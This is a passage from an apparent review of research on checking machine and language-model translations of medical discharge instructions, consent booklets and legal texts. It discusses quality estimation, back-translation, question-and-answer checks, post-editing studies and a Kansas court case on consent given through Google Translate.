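A fixed cut-off is simpler than a ranking. When Metzger flagged every translation that any of the stronger judges scored at 60 or below, only 4.5% of the sample needed review, and four-fifths of the flagged translations had major errors. But the rule missed nearly half of all major errors.

A weakness of this study is that the three models that served as the stronger judges also labelled which translations had major errors. They saw a published English translation when labelling, but they could still miss the same errors in both roles. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations personally. For the stronger judges, the chance that a translation with a major error ranked as riskier than one without fell from 97% under the models' labels to 92% under Metzger's. For the weaker judges, it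 fell from 89% to 79%.

Of these 500 translations, the stronger judges ranked 50 as most suspect, and 43 of those had a major error according to the human labels. Those 43 were 47% of the 91 translations with major errors, and any set of 50 could have included at most 55%. Metzger estimates that 2.9% of all the translations had major errors, against 6.9% of the main sample, so a reviewer of the whole collection would meet more false alarms.

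Some texts can go to a human translator without a model translating them first. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had three language models translate passages by the Greek physician Galen. In a work on the composition of drugs, the translations of two passages full of rare terms failed catastrophically, while those of the other passages scored close to translations from an easier work. The rarity of the terms predicted the failures very well. But the study had only 20 passages, so those two probably account for much of the relationship.

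Metzger's results are similar but weaker. Reading the fifth of passages with the most unusual wording would have caught an estimated 49% of major errors. A hospital could use a similar rule to send a sheet with an uncommon drug or procedure straight to a translator. But adding source difficulty to the stronger judges' scores of the finished translations made the ranking worse. Difficult wording makes an error more likely, but the translation may still be correct.

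### Where scores and clinicians disagree

Discharge instructions show why the choice of metric matters. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study of language-model translations into Spanish. The team, led by the emergency physician William Mundo, compared four automatic metrics with structured review by clinicians. Three metrics (BLEU, NIST and ROUGE) count shared words and phrases. The fourth turns texts into lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are.

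The metrics often gave high scores to translations in which clinicians found dangerous errors. They frequently missed wrong medication instructions, the omission of advice on when to return to hospital, and mistakes in negation or urgency. One researcher gave the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which, like the lost "No", can still score acceptably. Comparing meanings doesn't fully solve the problem, since general-purpose versions of the fourth metric may barely distinguish "daily" from "twice daily".

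Lammert's account gives no figures, so it is unclear how often these disagreements occur. Unlike quality estimation, the word-counting metrics also need a reference translation. A hospital could use them to compare models on old documents, but not to check a newly translated sheet for a patient. The team therefore recommends automatic metrics for choosing a model, structured human review for judging how well it performs in a given field, and targeted human checks wherever the clinical meaning matters most.

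Average scores become even less informative as models improve. In the Galen study, Zainaldin and colleagues found that none of the seven reference-based metrics they used could distinguish between high-quality translations. A hospital with a good model would have mostly such translations and would need to find the few bad ones among them.

### Reviewers who cannot read the translation

The reviewers discussed so far could read both languages. Often, though, the only person available is the physician who wrote the English and reads no Chinese, so highlighting characters in the Chinese sentence helps little. The physician can look at a quality score or use back-translation, which means having software translate the Chinese back into English and comparing the result with the original.

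Mehandru and colleagues compared these two aids in an experiment with 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese. Each physician first read the 28 sentences and their Chinese translations without help, decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then 30 of the physicians judged the same sentences again with the quality labels, and the other 35 did so with a back-translation by Google Translate. The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

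The main measure rewarded confident correct decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. For the translations that could do the most harm, however, back-translation helped much more than quality labels.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality labels |
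|---|---|---|---|
| Resume epilepsy medicines, with a week of a third drug | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics at stated doses for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take Norco for pain, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The two results are compatible because physicians with labels did better on adequate translations, while those with back-translations did better on inadequate ones. A clumsy back-translation probably made physicians suspicious of some good translations as well as bad ones. In a hospital, withholding a good translation means a delay or paying for a translator, while releasing the antibiotic sentence could lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

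The last row is a reason not to rely on either aid. The sentence in that row is the one most like the ibuprofen warning on the warfarin sheet, and most physicians in both groups made the wrong decision about it.

The physicians preferred the labels. Those who had seen labels rated their confidence in using the system in their clinical work at an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those who had seen back-translations. Back-translation exposed more of the harmful errors but inspired less confidence, perhaps because it made Google Translate's faults visible.

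The experiment's performance figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Google Translate and COMET-QE have both been overtaken. The study also covered only one language pair. The difference between the aids may stay relevant for longer than the percentages. A physician who sees a label has to take its verdict on trust, whereas one who sees a back-translation can check it against what the patient should do.

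### How back-translation hides and invents errors

Back-translation works well when the model drops the "No" from the warfarin sheet. "Tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" comes back as "Take ibuprofen for pain", and a nurse can see the problem without knowing Spanish.

Back-translation can hide other errors. Suppose the English mentions "discharge from the wound" and the model wrongly writes *alta de la herida*, using the word for release from hospital. The usual English for *alta* on a medical document is "discharge", so the phrase may well come back as "discharge from the wound". An English speaker would then see a perfect match even though the Spanish is nonsense. Oksanen describes early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect in the same way. That research also found almost no correlation between the scores of the translations and the scores of the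 round trips.

Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. *Tomar* means both "take" and "drink", so "No tome ibuprofeno para el dolor" might come back as "Don't drink ibuprofen for pain". The Spanish is correct and the back-translation introduced the error, but a reviewer who doesn't read Spanish can't tell which translation is wrong.

A better model should add fewer errors of its own during back-translation, but it may hide more of the errors already in the translation, because it can guess what a faulty sentence was supposed to mean and correct it. Metzger told the back-translating model to translate only the meaning of the text it was given and not to reconstruct the unseen source. A hospital should at least start a new session for the back-translation, because a model that can still see the English original may copy from it.

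In Metzger's tests, back-translation added little to other automatic signals. A combination of unusual source wording and disagreement between the three translations put 71.0% of major errors in the top fifth of the sample, and adding back-translation raised this to 72.5%. This is consistent with the physician experiment, because software compared the texts by counting matching strings of characters, whereas a physician can ignore a harmless change of wording and notice that a dose has doubled.

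### Lay users and question-and-answer checks

People without medical training also have to decide whether to pass on translations they can't read. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the United States with little or no Spanish. The participants imagined sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, they chose between sharing it as it was and asking for a bilingual review. They made each choice twice, first without help and then with one of four aids.

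Two of the aids, xCOMET's highlights on the Spanish words and a short written assessment by a language model, evaluated the translation directly. The other two let participants make their own comparison through a back-translation or a table of questions and answers.

To build the table, a language model writes questions about the English source and answers each one twice, first from the source and then from the back-translation. For the warfarin sheet, one question might be "Should the patient take ibuprofen for pain?" If the word "No" is missing from the translation, the answer is "No" from the source and "Yes" from the back-translation. The table shows matching and differing answers in different colours, so the user can go straight to the mismatch.

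| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written assessment by a model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

The gap between the question-and-answer table and back-translation could be due to chance. Both led fewer people to abandon a correct decision than the written assessments did, although participants rated all three as equally helpful. These results are relevant to the request from physicians in the 2023 experiment for a simple signal of whether the translation was correct and an explanation of where the errors were. A verdict with an explanation is easy to use, but people can readily believe it even when it is wrong.

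None of these aids makes an untrained person a safe last check. Even the best group was wrong in nearly a quarter of its decisions. Guessing would have been wrong in half, since half the translations were safe to share. With three of the four aids, participants were clearly better at recognising good translations than bad ones. An earlier study of 52 users, which Oksanen summarises, found that back-translation raised people's confidence without improving their translations.

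The question-and-answer method has been promising in automatic tests too. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) used it to simulate decisions to accept or reject biomedical translations in which professionals had marked the real errors. Decisions based on the similarity of the answers agreed with the professionals' marks 76% of the time, compared with 69% for an automatic comparison of the source with the back-translation and 64% for xCOMET's scores.

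However, comparing the answers in a different way cut the method's own result to 64%, so its advantage depends on the choice of comparison. The average match between answers was also only slightly lower for translations with critical errors (0.69) than for those with at most neutral ones (0.74). Because these averages are so close, any threshold is likely to misclassify many translations.

The table can reveal only errors that the questions cover. Participants saw fewer than three questions per translation on average, and an error in a dose does not appear if no question covers the dose. For discharge sheets, a hospital could require questions on every drug, dose, prohibition and reason to return. The table also misses errors that back-translation hides. If *alta de la herida* comes back as "discharge from the wound", both answers will mention discharge and the table will show a match.

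Even when an aid reveals an error, someone who doesn't read the target language can only withhold the translation, because correcting it takes a person who does. The law might not accept someone without the language as a reviewer at all. Back-translation and question tables therefore help choose what a bilingual reviewer reads. As with other selective review, the share of errors corrected is the share flagged multiplied by the share of those the reviewer fixes. If a physician with a back-translation stops 94% of bad antibiotic instructions and the bilingual reviewer fixes 90% of those, about 15% still reach patients uncorrected.

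## Evidence from medical texts

Experiments with planted errors show how many faults reviewers remove from a machine draft, but a hospital also needs to know how the reviewed draft compares with a professional translation. Brewster, Tse and colleagues, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, published such a comparison in October 2025. They started with 20 English discharge instructions that physicians at a large children's hospital had written for real patients. They then obtained three versions of each in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish:

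- a raw translation, which was GPT-4o's first answer to a two-sentence prompt
- a reviewed translation, for which a professional linguist post-edited the GPT-4o draft
- a professional translation, which a different linguist produced from the English

The 42 raters were professional linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, with six to eight for each language. They saw the versions in random order beside the English, without knowing which was which. They scored each version from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for meaning, risk of clinical harm and overall quality. The linguists also scored adequacy and fluency.

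Raters preferred the reviewed version in 46.5% of cases and the professional one in 28.4%. In the rest, they chose the raw version or had no preference. Review took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for professional translation. Review improved the raw drafts most in Armenian, where overall quality averaged 2.4 for the raw drafts, 3.9 for the reviewed ones and 3.6 for the professional translations.

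| Language | Raw against professional | Reviewed against professional, overall quality | Minutes to review | Minutes to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Arabic | Worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |

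Average scores did not capture everything raters noticed. In Bengali, the raw drafts scored 3.6 for overall quality and the professional translations scored 3.5, but raters chose the raw version only 22.1% of the time.

### How much depended on the linguists

The reviewed versions were rated above the professional translations in Armenian, Spanish and Bengali, the languages in which reviewers spent the most time and translators the least. Six languages are too few to establish a connection between time spent and quality, and the Chinese reviewers took almost as long as the Bengali ones. Still, different people produced the reviewed and professional versions, so the raters may partly have been comparing a careful linguist with a hurried one.

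The reviewed version also had an advantage because both a model and a person had worked on it. Brewster and colleagues describe the professional version as the work of one linguist and do not mention anyone else revising it. A revised professional translation might have scored higher.

The study does not describe the professional linguists as using a language model either. It therefore compares AI-led work with conventional translation and does not test the human-led mode, in which the translator could have asked a model to check the finished text for a missing "No".

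The time saving is large, but its size is uncertain because the linguists recorded their own times and the texts averaged only 75 words. Professional translation took 16.8 minutes per text, or about 225 minutes per 1,000 words, while the junior translators in the Belgian guideline experiment took between 44 and 210 minutes per 1,000 words, including proofreading. Some steps, such as opening the file and working out what the patient's problem is, take a fixed amount of time per text, so the times per word and the ratio between them might be different for a long document.

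Raters agreed moderately in five of the languages (0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely in Armenian (0.77), so the Armenian result is the most reliable. Brewster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for making dozens of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Somali and Armenian review

GPT-4o's Somali and Armenian drafts were the weakest, but reviewers spent very different amounts of time on them. The Armenian reviewers took 11.2 minutes per text, and their final versions were above professional quality. The Somali reviewers took 3.9 minutes, and the linguists rated their versions below professional work in adequacy and fluency, although the scores were still high. The Somali reviewers may have under-edited, leaving faults in weak drafts because the text was good enough to pass.

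The evidence for this is not conclusive. Arabic review was even quicker, and the reviewed Arabic matched professional work in overall quality. Only two linguists per language scored adequacy and fluency. All the Somali raters scored meaning, and they rated the reviewed and professional versions about equally (4.0 and 3.9). The Somali professional translations may also have been unusually good, since they took longer than those in any other language.

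If a language has poor drafts but short review times, a hospital should have a second linguist recheck some of the reviewed texts.

In Armenian, thorough review saved the reviewers less than two minutes per text, and the difference could be due to chance. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* warns that correcting a poor draft may take more effort than translating by hand. It suggests that hospitals begin with texts and languages that the model handles well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish, and leave harder ones, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to translators.

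### Average harm and harmful errors

Brewster and colleagues reported harm as an average rating, which can hide a dangerous text. If raters give 19 texts a 5 and one dangerous text a 1, the average is 4.8.

The sample is also too small to show that harmful errors are rare. Even if reviewers had found none in a language's 20 texts, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The study supports the claim that linguists can turn GPT-4o drafts into texts that readers rate about as highly as professional translations, but it does not report how often critical errors remain in either kind of text.

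Martos and colleagues counted harmful errors, but only in unedited machine translations and professional translations. They divided 34 discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is a neural translation system, not a language model. The hospital's informatics leaders had strongly preferred this kind of system because they feared a language model might invent content.

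Professional translators who did not know the source of each version scored every section. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could delay or impair care, or harm the patient. In one translation, an instruction for the family to check a child's feeding tube became an instruction to check the "test tube". In another, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

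The table gives the number of sections with such an error. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows what share of the bad machine-translated sections a reviewer would have to fix, without adding new errors, to match the professional translation.

| Language | Bad sections, raw machine translation | Bad sections, professional translation | Share a reviewer must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 0% |
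| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 67% |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 86% |

Unaided professionals fixed 62.5% of the planted errors in *Smarter edits?* and 44% in the experiment by Sarti and colleagues. If reviewers fixed 62.5% of the bad sections, the Chinese translation would still have 29, the same as professional work, and the Somali would have 51, well over twice as many as professional work. If they fixed 44%, the Somali would have 76. The comparison is rough because the planted errors were in other languages and those drafts were much better. A conscientious reviewer would probably discard such a bad Somali draft and translate the text again, but a reviewer who spends four minutes on it will not.

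The professional translators made at least one clinically significant error in 20 of the 34 Chinese documents, 13 of the Vietnamese, 11 of the Somali and 4 of the Spanish. These rates are much higher than the 1% to 3% in the earlier leaflet example, partly because the definition includes errors that would only delay care. Only one translator scored each section, so scoring may have been stricter for some languages than others. Even so, the counts are a strong reason to check human translations too.

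For Spanish, the machine and the professionals had equal numbers of bad sections, but these were spread over eight of the machine's documents and four of the professionals'. The difference in documents could be due to chance in a sample of 34. The share of bad documents is still a more useful measure than the number of bad sections, because a patient receives a whole document.

Extra training on the hospital's own translations did little to close the gaps. The team supplied the software with 1,917 approved Spanish documents, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese. Bilingual staff then compared the results on two instructions per language and found an improvement only in Vietnamese. The vendor did not offer this training for Somali, where it was needed most.

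### Language models in Spanish

Raw output has come closest to professional work in Spanish. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o an engineered prompt and 20 real paediatric instructions in August 2024. Three medical translators assessed its translations and professional ones with MQM. The average scores differed by 1.6 points out of 100, within the five-point limit the researchers had set for equivalence. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations, and on average 52% of the translators' ratings favoured its version.

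The five-point limit is generous for discharge instructions. Under the basic MQM formula, five points is the penalty for one major error per 100 words. If the study used the standard penalties, two sets of translations could count as equivalent even if one had an extra major error in every 100-word sheet. The measured difference was much smaller than five points, so the generous limit is a weakness of the test more than of GPT-4o's result.

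Emergency department texts are shorter and less tidy. Carreras Tartak (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 100 randomly chosen instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters scored the translations, which averaged between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on every measure, including the risk of harm.

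Any score of 3 or lower triggered a second look, and this happened once. One evaluator objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the team judged it an acceptable term, used alongside *concusión*. The study had no professional translations for comparison.

Finding no harmful errors in 100 texts is encouraging, but about 3% of such texts could still contain one. The evaluators may also have missed some errors, as professional post-editors did in the experiments with planted errors.

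### Other languages and newer models

Wu and colleagues tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency physician wrote four instructions of 65 to 109 words, and one professional translator per language scored the translations. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

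The translators found potentially harmful errors by the other two tools but none by ChatGPT-4. Most were in explanations of the diagnosis and in abbreviations, though the paper's total of five does not clearly match its breakdown by language. Each tool produced only 12 translations, so ChatGPT-4's true rate of potentially harmful errors could still be more than 20%.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* tested the newest models in these medical studies: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 documents, including cancer education materials and vaccine information sheets, into eight languages. For the main measure, a program called LaBSE scored how similar the English original and a back-translation were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

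The averages ranged from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have little digital text, scored about as well as Spanish and Vietnamese. By contrast, HealthDay (2024) reported that ChatGPT and Google Translate had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole when researchers compared them with professional translators on paediatric discharge instructions. Newer models have probably improved in such languages, but the size of the improvement is unclear because people judged the older translations and software judged the newer ones.

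When the researchers back-translated the professional translations, these scored only 0.92 to 0.94, lower than Claude Opus 4.5's and no better than those of several other models. These scores do not necessarily mean that Claude translated better than the professionals. The measure favors literal translations because they tend to come back in almost the same words, so a professional who rephrases an English sentence to help patients follow it will lose points.

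A model might repair its own mistakes when back-translating, so the researchers also tested back-translation by a different model. The average similarity changed by less than 0.001. This rules out a large advantage from using the same model twice, though a different model can also repair a faulty sentence.

Scores differed more between languages when the translations were compared directly with professional ones. The average COMET score was 0.879 for languages with plenty of digital text and 0.837 for those with little. The Tagalog translations also kept 68% of the English medical terms on the researchers' list. Keeping these terms may be normal usage in Tagalog, or it may leave patients with words they don't know, and similarity scores can't distinguish the two.

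Human raters still scored human translations higher than a model's in another language with little digital text. For *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. The model received ten example translations and then corrected the spelling in its own output. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals compared the model's translations of 100 of these short texts with a professional's, without knowing which were which. For medical accuracy, the human translations averaged 4.53 out of 5 and the model's 4.18. For fluency, the averages were 4.33 and 3.86.

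Almost all of this evidence concerns models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 date from 2024, and even the models in the multi-method study have successors. Current models probably make fewer errors in raw translations, which would lower e in the residual formula. The ranking of languages may also change. The older studies give no reason to assume that a current model is safe in Somali or Armenian, and the recent evidence of equal quality across languages comes from automatic scores.

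### Why the studies disagree

Two studies of Bengali translation reached very different results. Brewster and colleagues found raw GPT-4o translations about as good as professional ones. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, compared a Google Translate version of a cancer booklet with a professional translation. Independent assessors found 11 critical errors in the machine version and one in the professional version. The machine version turned a statement that the medicine would "kill as many myeloma cells as possible" into an instruction for the patient to do so.

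The studies tested different systems, and a booklet has more room for errors than a 75-word discharge note. The measures also differed, since Brewster and colleagues averaged several raters' impressions, while the booklet's assessors listed individual errors. A text with a few dangerous sentences can still make a fair general impression, and the assessors did credit the machine-translated booklet with "a reasonable level of comprehension" overall.

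The choice of measure matters most for rare, serious errors. If one translation in each study had dropped the "not" from "Do not take ibuprofen" and the evaluators had noticed, the effect on the result would have varied greatly from study to study.

| Study | Measure | Effect of one lost "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | Average harm rating for 20 texts | A fall of at most 0.2 on a five-point scale |
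| Ray and colleagues | Average MQM score for 20 texts | A fall of about 1.25 points out of 100, for a text of 100 words and standard penalties |
| Martos and colleagues | Sections with a clinically significant error | One more bad section in 148 |
| Carreras Tartak | Texts with any score of 3 or lower | One more bad text in 100 |
| *Multi-Method Validation* | Similarity of original and back-translation | Probably very little |

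Only the counts tell a hospital what it most needs to know, which is how many patients would receive a dangerous text.

The type of text also affects the results. In the 2025 preprint *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested six systems on two fictitious summaries of palliative care consultations. One was in plain language for a patient, and the other was a letter between clinicians, full of abbreviations. In Chinese, the BLEU score of Google's Gemma 2 model fell from 0.52 on the plain summary to 0.25 on the letter. In Vietnamese, the scores barely changed. Two texts are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason not to apply findings from patient leaflets to clinical letters.

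Professional translations are not a uniform standard. Li and colleagues bought theirs from a certified medical translation service, which told them that the Chinese and Vietnamese versions were entirely human work. The Arabic version began as an AI draft that a translator then reviewed, so it was AI-led by the definitions used here. This could have affected the scores. In Arabic, Google Translate did slightly better on the difficult letter than on the plain summary, perhaps because its wording resembled that of the AI draft. Li and colleagues suggest instead that longer sentences gave the system more context.

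If agencies commonly produce translations by reviewing machine output, some comparisons of machine and professional translation actually compare raw and reviewed machine output. In future studies, researchers should ask the agency how it produced each text.

### What readers understood

An accurate translation can still fail if the patient doesn't understand it. Hibbs and colleagues tested understanding directly with adults in London who preferred medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, a related language that is rarely written. The participants were healthy, but the researchers asked them to imagine supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer. They randomly assigned 61 participants to read the Google Translate version of the booklet and 60 to read the professional translation.

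The main question was whether readers understood that the treatment could prolong and improve life but not cure the disease. Ten readers of the machine translation (16.4%) and nine readers of the professional translation (15.0%) understood this. The two groups also did about equally well on a wider set of questions, although the texts differed by ten critical errors.

This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. Few people in either group understood the main point, so the test was unlikely to show the benefit of a better translation. On a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure myeloma, 39% of the first group and 48% of the second answered correctly, while guessing would have produced about 50%. The statistical estimate is also compatible with a threefold difference in the odds in either direction. A comprehension test can reveal an error only if a question covers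 the sentence that contains it.

The more useful finding came from a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter, in which 91 of the participants took part one to two weeks later. About half received the usual English consent form, and the others received a professionally translated form with English and Bengali on alternate lines. Of those given the bilingual form, 60% understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 35% of those given the English form. With the bilingual form, participants could read the Bengali themselves, and the interpreter could read out the translated medical terms instead of improvising them.

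Having a good written translation at all therefore had a much clearer effect than how the booklet was translated. If careful human-led work is too slow or expensive for most forms, patients may receive them only in English, and a well-reviewed AI-led translation could do more good than that. The experiment did not test this possibility, because the bilingual form was a professional translation.

Readers' ratings of how easily they understand a translation are a poor substitute for testing their comprehension. In *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, Ako, Sugawara and colleagues (2026) tested 24 native speakers of Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Burmese on information about three medicines, which Google Translate had translated from Japanese. The Indonesian readers gave the text some of the highest ratings for ease of understanding,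 but chose wrong answers about two of the medicines more often than the other groups.

Instructions for use caused particular difficulty. The patient was to take one medicine, loxoprofen, a painkiller of the same type as ibuprofen, only when symptoms appeared. Five of the seven Indonesian readers chose that answer, but only one of the five Burmese readers did, and six of the seven Vietnamese readers chose "other". Some readers may have understood the medicine sheet but misunderstood the question, because Google Translate had also translated the questionnaire and the researchers had only checked its grammar with ChatGPT. The study also had no professional translation for comparison, so it can't show how many of the difficulties a human translator would have avoided.

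Some researchers want comprehension to be the main standard. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, an article from a language-industry news outlet, describes a Stanford team's proposal from February 2026. An AI tool would pass only if patients who read its translations understood their instructions at least as well as patients who read certified human translations. Studies would typically test whether patients can identify safe behaviour after reading their discharge instructions. The thresholds would be strictest for high-stakes texts, such as medication instructions where a mistake could be life-threatening. For new kinds of tool, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text, independent bodies would have to run the studies before any clinical use, while hospitals would focus on monitoring whether performance stayed stable. Researchers would publicly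 register their studies in advance so that they could not publish only favourable results.

The proposed test would detect correct translations that use words the patient doesn't know, which accuracy scores miss. But the London results show that an AI translation could pass simply because the professional version was equally hard to understand. Any such test would also need to set a minimum level of understanding and include questions about every dose and prohibition. Chukwuebuka Anyaegbuna, the proposal's first author, also led the multi-method validation, which used only automatic scores and would not meet this standard.

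### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares AI-led with human-led work as defined here. The study by Brewster and colleagues comes closest, but nothing indicates that its professional translators used a model for terms, repeated passages or checks. None of the medical studies recorded what patients did, such as whether they took the right dose or returned to hospital when they should have. The experiment by Mehandru and colleagues recorded physicians' decisions.

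A fair trial would have the same translators work in both modes, with different documents randomly assigned to each, so that differences in skill between translators did not decide the outcome. Several evaluators would then check the finished texts for critical errors, including some planted to measure how many the evaluators caught. If AI-led work left a critical error in 4% of documents and human-led work in 2%, researchers would need about 1,100 documents in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 50 times the number of source texts in the study by Brewster and colleagues. Researchers would need roughly that many for each language they assessed separately.

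## Evidence from courts, public services and emergencies

Courts and public authorities use machine translation for texts that can determine whether someone keeps a home or may stay in a country. Researchers have measured translation errors much less in these settings than in hospitals, and reviewing these texts involves different demands.

Legal terms often have no exact equivalent in another language, because each belongs to a particular legal system. In English contract law, "consideration" is what one party gives in return for the other's promise. Spanish law has no such requirement, so a translator has to explain the idea or choose a Spanish term that covers only part of it. A model may write *consideración*, which means thought or respect, and a bilingual reviewer without legal training may accept the word because it looks familiar.

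The exact wording can also decide a case. Suppose a notice gives a tenant ten days from the day she receives it, but the translation says ten days from the date of the letter. She still knows she has to act soon, but she has the wrong deadline. In *Machine Translation*, a guide for US state courts, Spulak (2025) warns that someone who misses a hearing because of a mistranslated date could be arrested or lose the case by default.

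Patients who receive an odd instruction can ask a nurse about it, but asylum seekers often can't read the English version of their own statement, which is what the official reads. If it gives the wrong date for an arrest, the official may conclude that the asylum seeker has changed their story, without anyone suspecting the translation. In an emergency there may be no time for review, because a person texting about a break-in needs an answer within minutes.

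The medical studies counted harmful errors in hundreds of translated passages. For courts and public services, the evidence is a few experiments on quality, a visit to one emergency service and many reports of failures. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because they leave out translations that caused no trouble and errors that nobody noticed. None of this evidence shows what share of critical errors in legal texts are caught.

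### A police search with no competent reviewer

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether a driver had consented to a search when the only translation came from Google Translate.

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and the trooper spoke no Spanish. The trooper typed English questions into Google Translate on the laptop in his patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen and answered aloud. The trooper eventually typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. The trooper said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper found about 14 pounds (6 kg) of methamphetamine and cocaine.

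Google Translate's Spanish for the first version of the question was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The English verb "search" can mean to look through something or to look for it. *Buscar* means to look for, so the Spanish literally means "Can I look for the car?" The usual verb for a police search of a car is *registrar*. The same software translated the Spanish back as "Can I find the car?" The trooper could have run that check during the stop, and it would probably have alerted him to the error.

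Two professional interpreters testified at the hearing. One had reviewed the recording and counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. The patrol car's camera had captured his spoken answers, but there was no record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. The court therefore could not tell which question Cruz-Zamora was answering when he said "yeah, go".

The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court found that it had failed to do so. The government also argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use it to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a warrantless search, especially when more reliable options existed. The court excluded the drugs from evidence.

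Courts have reached different results on similar facts. In a 2017 Texas case that the Kansas court discussed, an officer also used *buscar*, but he had first asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. The Texas court admitted the evidence. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* describes another case, in which Google Translate used *registrar*, the right verb. The government offered no evidence of what the word meant, and the court was not convinced that the translation was accurate. A court may therefore reject even a correct translation if no competent reader has confirmed it.

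A current language model given the context that a police officer is speaking would probably use *registrar*, but the trooper would still be unable to check the translation. In an earlier Kansas case, the officer gave the driver a written request in Spanish. A translator can prepare such a form, and a second person can revise it, before any stop.

### Hong Kong judgments

The largest test on court texts comes from Hong Kong, where English and Chinese are both official legal languages. For *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2026) collected 344 English judgments of the Court of Final Appeal from 1997 to 2022, along with their professional Chinese translations. They had 13 language models translate from English, first alone and then as a team of seven agents. In the team, one agent looks up terms in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's glossary, another translates, and four check the meaning, terminology,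 citations and style. The translation goes back for correction until the checkers have no more comments or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

The team approach raised GPT-4o's xCOMET score from 69.4 to 85.1 out of 100, and the other models made similar gains. Xuan and Kit also removed one component at a time for three of the weaker models. Scores fell by 4.6 to 4.8 points without the glossary, and by about 3 points without the agent that compares the meaning of the two texts.

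The glossary makes Hong Kong an unusually favourable case. Its Chinese legal terms already stand for concepts of English-style common law, so the translator does not have to find equivalents in a different legal system. A model translating the same judgment for a court in Spain would need such equivalents and would have no official list that supplies them.

Ten certified legal translators then rated three versions of one 2021 judgment, divided into 200 paragraphs, without knowing where each version came from. The official human translation scored highest for coherence and style, while the agent team's version, produced using GPT-4o, scored highest for accuracy of legal meaning.

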